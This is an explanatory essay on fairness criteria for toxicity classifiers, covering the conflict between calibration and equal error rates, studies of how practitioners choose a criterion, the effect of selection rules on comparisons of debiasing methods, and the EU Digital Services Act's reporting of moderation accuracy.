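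Hedden separately argues that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence for different groups, so people would be treated differently because of their group. He notes that this supports only sufficiency, the weaker requirement that people with equal scores have equal chances of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. Lily Hu objected in 2025 that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong, unless it predicts perfectly. What the score means for a person therefore depends on which of their groups one considers. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that a lack of calibration does not seem to entail unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently.

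Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B, which depend only on the room. Hedden is inclined to give up the requirement to ignore the group, which many people would find hard to accept if the groups were races.

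### What we should believe and what we should do

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman rejects the idea that calibration and error rates are rival definitions of one thing. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
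| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Positive results that are correct | 75% | 76% |
| Healthy people who test positive | 59% | 8% |
| Sick people who test negative | 9% | 58% |

A positive test result is equally good evidence of illness for Greens and Blues, so a doctor should believe it equally in both groups. But the test gives most healthy Greens a false alarm and misses most sick Blues. Hellman argues that predictive parity is the wrong kind of measure for fairness because it concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat people.

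Both steps are open to dispute. Hedden's example of the guest at the club suggests that some beliefs are unfair in themselves. Beliefs also guide actions, so a moderator who trusts an unreliable score will remove the wrong comments.

Hellman defends error rates more cautiously than ProPublica does. Hellman argues that anyone who sets a threshold decides how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, and that fairness requires making that judgment the same way for every group. In the example, the false positive rate is about 6.5 times the false negative rate for Greens, but only about one-seventh of it for Blues. Hellman considers such a difference a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the test may be adding to an earlier injustice. It does not prove unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

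It is unclear how much suspicion a difference in error ratios warrants. In the moderation example with one threshold, the platform gives each kind of mistake the same weight for both groups. Yet the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is about 42 times as high for comments about gay people as for comments about nurses. An auditor who treated such a difference as a warning sign would flag the platform, although by Hellman's standard it has done nothing wrong in weighing the errors.

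According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King defended a similar test in 2025. They argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that someone does not. Their test faces the same difficulty with base rates, but their argument gives a reason why the ratio might matter.

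Sandra Mayson and David Gray Grant note that COMPAS's higher false positive rate for Black people seems unfair if false positives lead to prison, but not if the scores decide who receives helpful services. This supports Hellman's link between error rates and action, but it also means that whether any gap in error rates is unfair depends on how the scores are used.

Hellman's preferred remedy is better prediction. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones, so an algorithm given each defendant's race could use housing information only for white defendants. Hellman argues that American law allows this more often than developers assume. On this point Hellman agrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel, though they disagree about what error rates show.

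### Equal weight and matched groups

Robert Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that treating people fairly means giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group. If an error harms one group more, the decision-maker should set a different threshold for that group, as the cost formula also implies.

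Unequal false positive rates can be compatible with equal concern for each group. In the moderation example, one in five comments that score 0.8 is benign, whichever group the comment mentions, so flagging any of them carries the same risk of a mistake. The false positive rate is higher for comments about gay people because a larger share of the harmless ones resemble toxic comments, not because the platform accepts a greater risk of error when it flags them.

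Someone who knows their comment is harmless may find this unconvincing. They would compare it with other harmless comments, and those about gay people are more likely to be removed. Kleinberg and colleagues give the same reason for wanting harmless people in each group to have equal average scores, since those in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve higher scores. Grant adds that disadvantaged people often lack the features that would show they are good risks. For example, someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may have no way of proving it. Giving every error the same weight does not help that person, because the available evidence does not show that they would repay.

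Fabian Beigang tries to keep both kinds of criterion. Part of Beigang's approach is to separate prediction, which should be free of systematic error, from allocation, which should distribute benefits and burdens justly. A score may then be fair even if a platform uses it to make unjust decisions. Hedden makes a similar distinction. But the distinction alone does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal average scores, because both are criteria for the score itself.

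Beigang proposed in 2023 comparing only matched members of each group, who are alike in every respect except the group itself. Suppose the score in the moderation example captures everything in a comment that bears on its toxicity. One can then pair as many comments about nurses as possible with comments about gay people that have the same score. This gives 600 pairs at 0.05, 50 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.8. In each half of the matched sample, 63 of the 660 comments are toxic, so the base rates are equal. A threshold of 2/3 gives both halves the same false positive rate, false negative rate and share of flags that are correct.

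The matched comparison leaves out most of what people were complaining about. Of the 36 wrong flags on comments about gay people, 34 fall outside the matched sample because they had no counterpart among the comments about nurses. Matching shows that similar comments receive similar treatment, but not that the extra burden on gay people is acceptable.

It is also hard to say when two people are alike in every respect except race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection to counterfactual fairness applies here too. If education, for example, is part of what makes someone a man or a woman in a given society, matching people on education removes part of the group difference the method is meant to isolate. Naftali Weinberger replies that one can compare the signals by which others recognise a person's race or sex without first deciding what race or sex is.

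### A moral dilemma, or requirements that never existed?

On a pessimistic reading, the impossibility theorem means that unfairness is unavoidable. If fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, and no realistic classifier has both, then every realistic classifier is unfair in some way. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to this view when they write that almost any set of scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias", though they do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict. Hedden quotes others who go further, including Gabbrielle Johnson, who concludes that there is "no such thing as an unbiased program".

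Corbett-Davies and Goel regard the theorem mainly as a conflict between several flawed criteria, so they think it sets no deep limit on fair prediction. Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from the coin example. On this view, the theorem doesn't prove that fairness is impossible, just as a conflict between two bad definitions of health wouldn't prove that everyone is ill. Ben Green and Hu likewise say that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

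The theorem alone cannot show whether fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria. The pessimists need a further argument that it does, and their opponents need one that it does not. Hedden's case provides such an argument against requirements meant to hold for every possible group, but it does not rule out a narrower duty towards groups with a history of mistreatment. If calibration and equal error rates were both duties of that kind, the dilemma would return for those groups, which are the ones people worry about most.

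Many writers treat violations of the criteria only as evidence of possible unfairness, which makes a dilemma less likely. Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a warning, and Hedden accepts that violating the criteria may be evidence of unfairness. Souverain and Égré would use a gap in flagging rates to detect a possible problem, but equalized odds to guide its correction. On this view, the theorem implies that some warning will appear whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but not that somebody has been wronged each time.

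Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the whole debate is misguided because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague connection with what happens to people. Narayanan argues that one has to study the organisation that uses the algorithm. Hedden also thinks the remedy may lie outside the algorithm, and draws an analogy with a congestion charge. If the charge is hard on poorer drivers, a government can cut their taxes instead of complicating the charge. But Hedden admits that other remedies are sometimes unavailable, and that there may then be good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

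Giving up the statistical criteria does not remove the conflict between people's interests. In the moderation example, replacing the single threshold with separate ones that equalize false positive rates saves 15 harmless comments about gay people from removal but lets through 60 more toxic ones. It also removes 25 more harmless comments about nurses and catches 25 more toxic ones. People who think fairness never required equal error rates will reject this change more readily, but they still have to weigh the harm to an author whose harmless comment is removed against the harm to a person who is abused.

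## How researchers and platforms choose a criterion

A platform has to pick a classifier and a threshold even while philosophers disagree about fairness. It can start from what it will do with the scores and ask whom each kind of mistake would harm. Dixon and colleagues' example of the word "gay" showed that the same faulty score can harm a comment's author if a website deletes flagged comments, but help the author if moderators review them before other comments. The researchers therefore call the model's fault "unintended bias" and keep the word "fairness" for its effects on people. Developers who don't know how websites will use a model can only try to reduce its bias, in the hope of making many uses fairer, while a platform can be more specific because it knows its own use.

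### Three uses of one score

Suppose a platform could use the same toxicity score in any of these ways:

| Use | Who bears a wrong flag | Who bears a miss | Criterion that seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting comments automatically | The author, and readers who wanted the comment | The people it attacks, and other readers | Equal false positive rates |
| Ordering a queue for moderators | Mainly the moderators, who lose time | The people it attacks, if no moderator reaches it | Calibration within groups |
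| Warning authors before they post | The author, who may reword the comment or give up | The people it attacks, if a warning would have stopped the author | Counterfactual token fairness |

When a platform deletes comments automatically, nobody checks the decision before it takes effect. Equal false positive rates give harmless comments the same chance of staying up, whichever group they mention. This is the right aim if wrongly deleting a comment is worse than leaving abuse up, if wrongful deletion does about equal harm whichever group the comment mentions, and if raters label benign comments reliably. A platform that also owes every group equal protection from abuse needs equal true positive rates too, and the two conditions together are called equalized odds.

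The best argument against choosing equal false positive rates is the earlier one for calibrated scores and a single threshold. To equalize false positive rates, a platform usually has to delete one comment and keep another that is just as likely to be toxic.

In a review queue, moderators read comments from the highest score down and delete only those they judge toxic. A wrong flag wastes their time but doesn't harm the commenter if the comment stays up until it is reviewed. If moderators judge accurately, have time for a fixed number of comments, and consider all toxic comments equally harmful, they should check the comments most likely to be toxic. A given score therefore has to correspond to the same probability of toxicity in every group. In the earlier three-score example, moderators with time for 190 of the 2,000 comments would check every comment that scores 0.8 and find 152 toxic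 ones.

But with those checks, moderators would find 51% of the toxic comments about gay people and only 10% of those about nurses. Nurses could reasonably ask for equal true positive rates. The platform could bring both rates to about 38% by having moderators skip 45 comments about gay people that score 0.8 and check 45 about nurses that score 0.5. They would find about 139 toxic comments instead of 152. If the platform also holds comments back until a moderator has read them, the score determines how long each author waits, so it matters whether harmless comments about the two groups get similar scores.

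A warning lets the author decide whether to post. An author who sees a warning on "My gay friend is visiting" may replace "gay" with "straight" and see the warning disappear. The author will probably conclude that the platform objects to the word "gay". If giving that impression is the main harm, the swap test is the natural criterion, provided that pairs in which the swap changes the meaning are exempt. The best argument against relying on it is that a classifier can pass the test and still warn people who write in African American English more often than others, until some of them stop posting. Requiring equal false positive rates across authors' dialects would address this harm, but the platform would have to estimate each author's dialect.

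### What practitioners chose

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) studied how people who work with machine learning choose a fairness criterion. They asked 24 participants from four American institutions to pick a toxicity classifier for a new social media platform. Half had some training or work experience in AI fairness, and two more had extensive research experience in it.

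Model A was an ordinary classifier. The researchers had trained model B to give the same answer when an identity term changes, and model C to be about equally accurate on comments about different groups. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the shares of toxic and benign comments that a model labels correctly:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
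| Comments that keep their label when the identity term changes | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average gap in balanced accuracy between minority groups and all comments | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |

Participants first saw each model's overall accuracy, then its accuracy on comments about particular groups, and then its labels for four sentences with different identity terms filled in. Finally, they ran ten checks of their own. After each stage they said which model they would deploy:

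| After seeing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy by group | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Sentences with swapped terms | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Their own checks | 38% | 46% | 17% |

At each of the first three stages, the most popular model was the one trained for the measure shown. Models B and C were almost equal on all three summary measures, yet participants strongly preferred C at one stage and B at the next. However, the sample was small, and the fixed order of the stages may explain part of the change.

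The participants' reasons show that they disagreed about which mistake matters more. At the first stage, most of those who chose model A wanted to catch as much abuse as possible, while a few others thought it worse to flag harmless posts. The ten who chose A at the second stage all said that it was best at catching abuse of minorities. It caught 94.2% of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people, but it also wrongly flagged 40.5% of the benign ones. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that accuracy figures for each group did not make the unfairness clear enough, and suggest adding a direct measure of equalized odds. But some of the ten may have understood the figures and cared more about the targets of abuse than about authors.

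At the third stage, people who chose model B said that changing someone's identity should not change the label. One participant who preferred A objected that B labelled everything non-toxic, and thought most of the sentences were slightly toxic. The objection has some merit, because a classifier that never flags anything passes every swap test. Participants ran 97 swap tests with their own sentences or terms, but none used a pair in which the swap changes whether the sentence is an insult, which is where the swap test is most likely to mislead.

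The instructions did not specify what would happen to flagged posts. Some participants assumed the platform would remove these posts, and some complained that they did not know how serious each kind of mistake would be. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend considering what happens to wrongly flagged posts, and whether the audience is especially vulnerable, before choosing a model.

### Motives that do not match the measures

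Researchers often leave out the same information. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined 146 papers on bias in language technology, including 17 on hate speech detection and 15 on sentiment analysis. They found that 16% of the 146 gave a vague motive or none, and that 32% had no apparent moral concern, often treating bias only as a cause of poor system performance.

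Papers with a clear motive did not always measure the harm that motivated them. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes things such as jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. For example, a researcher might warn that biased software will make people lose jobs, then test only whether changing the name in a sentence changes its score. The test may reveal a stereotype, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a job. Blodgett and colleagues argue that stereotyping is harmful in itself, so researchers don't need to justify studying it by speculating about later effects.

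Blodgett and colleagues also found researchers using "racial bias" for quite different problems. Some meant that sentiment scores change with the name in a sentence, which concerns the people mentioned. Others meant that text in African American English receives high toxicity scores, which concerns the people who write it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also ask them to draw on research about language and social hierarchy and to learn from the communities that the systems affect.

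Reviews of later work show that the problem persists, but they cover different topics and count different things, so it is hard to tell whether there has been any improvement. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that only two of 15 papers defined bias and related terms. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, found narrow ideas of bias that centred on gender. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) has the most encouraging figures. It found that 75% of the papers it reviewed defined bias concretely, though only 45% clearly explained the moral reasoning behind their choices. Its reported percentages are all multiples of 5, so the sample may have been as small as 20 papers.

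### How the selection rule changes the winner

Even after researchers choose a fairness measure, which method looks best depends on the versions they compare. Most methods for reducing bias have a setting that gives up some accuracy for more fairness, so each method produces many versions of a classifier. Researchers usually compare one version from each method.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, tested how much the selection rule matters. They compared four methods on the task of predicting people's professions from short biographies, with a fairness score based on equal true positive rates across four groups defined by gender and economic status. They judged each selected version by its distance from a perfect classifier, with both accuracy and fairness at 100:

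distance = √((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²)

An ordinary classifier with an accuracy of 82 and a fairness score of 58 is therefore 45.7 from perfect. The table shows the distances under four of their seven selection rules. INLP repeatedly removes information about the group from the text's representation, and the other three methods are variants of adversarial training:

| Rule for selecting a version | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
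|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness that costs at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |

A different method ranks first under each rule, so the inventor of any of the four methods could publish a comparison in which it came first, without changing the data or the definition of fairness. Some of the differences are tiny, but selecting for fairness alone moved A-ADV from first place to third because that rule does not account for how much accuracy a version loses.

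Han and colleagues propose comparing the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that each method offers, and DADV then comes out slightly ahead. This is useful for comparing methods, but a platform still has to choose a single version to deploy. The distance also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of fairness, which Han and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every application.

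Researchers must also decide how to compare the groups. Suppose one classifier catches 50% of the abuse aimed at one group and 60% of the abuse aimed at another, while a second classifier catches 72% and 84%. The first has the smaller gap (10 points compared with 12), but the second has a ratio closer to 1 (0.86 compared with 0.83) and catches much more of the abuse aimed at each group. Han and colleagues recommend using the lowest group score if the aim is to help the worst-served group, and a gap or ratio if the aim is equality. They ask researchers to report and explain their choice.

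### What the law requires platforms to report

Some regulators do use a recognisable fairness criterion. Ashktorab and colleagues give the example of the "80% rule" in American employment guidelines, a relaxed form of demographic parity under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The rule would work badly for moderation because even a perfect classifier could fail it. With base rates of 28.4% and 8%, a classifier that made no mistakes would leave up 71.6% of the comments about gay people and 92% of the others, a ratio of 0.78.

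The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these down by official language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a template with three measures: accuracy, precision (the share of removals that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate).

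Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, and equal opportunity requires equal recall. The law requires platforms only to disclose these figures, so it imposes neither criterion. By Chouldechova's equation, if posts in one language broke the rules more often than posts in another, a classifier with equal precision and recall in both languages would still have unequal false positive rates.

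A breakdown by language also cannot show how a platform treats different groups who use the same language. A platform could remove harmless German posts about Muslims far more often than other harmless German posts, and the comparison between German and French would not change. The regulation comes closest to group fairness in its instructions for a written description, under which platforms should explain, "where possible", how errors vary across groups such as demographic categories.

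The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight large platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, describing its figures in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as organised by country.

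The overall figures are also hard to compare. If a platform calculated all three measures from the same content, they determine what share of that content broke the rules:

share breaking the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
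|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

A 96% violation rate is very unlikely among ordinary TikTok posts, so the company probably tested its systems on content it had already selected as suspicious, or calculated the measures from different samples. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one sample, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 89.6%. Averaging the results of several systems could explain this. Precision depends on how common violations are in the sample, so higher precision on one platform does not show that its classifier is better.

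The law also does not define what counts as accurate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that a platform could have experts check a random sample, or simply count how many decisions it reversed after complaints. In a report that predates the template, X used the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country to represent its error rate.

Appeals are a poor basis for comparing groups because some groups may appeal more often than others. Suppose a platform deletes 1,000 comments from each of two groups, 100 of them wrongly, and reverses every wrongful deletion that is appealed. If users appeal half of the wrongful deletions in one group and a tenth in the other, the apparent error rates are 5% and 1%, although the true rate is 10% for both. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta show that successful appeals can still establish a minimum number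 of wrongful removals, if the reversals were admissions of error. But they warn that such counts cannot show whether a system discriminates.

Meta also began publishing a worldwide figure for "enforcement precision" in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), to measure its progress in making fewer mistakes. This figure can improve while precision for a small group gets worse.

### Reporting several measures

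Because each measure misses something, researchers commonly advise reporting more than one. Ashktorab and colleagues want developers to see both group comparisons and swap tests, and Han and colleagues ask for the number of texts in each group as well as the fairness results. Reporting this information makes it harder to hide a serious fault behind a good average.

A platform that reports every measure must still choose which classifier to use. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments about one group and 3% of those about another, and catches 60% and 80% of the toxic comments about them. A second wrongly flags 2% and 6%, and catches 75% and 76%. The first treats authors more equally and the second protects targets more equally, but the platform can deploy only one. The practitioners were still divided at the end of their study, after they had seen every kind of measure.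 Adding more tests may not help. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading language models and found that the tests ranked the models differently.

Reporting many measures also lets a developer emphasise whichever one makes a classifier look best. Agarwal and colleagues identify a similar weakness in the European rules, which require platforms to disclose their accuracy but not to set a target beforehand. To guard against this, a platform could publish its fairness criterion, the groups it will compare and the largest gap it will accept, all before it sees the results. Outsiders could then check whether the platform had met its standard, but this would not show that the standard was a good one.

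Blodgett and colleagues advise involving the affected communities, which would give people who live with the classifier's mistakes a say in that standard. Those people may disagree with one another. For example, one gay user may care most about being able to write about their life without having posts removed, while another may care most about not having to read abuse.
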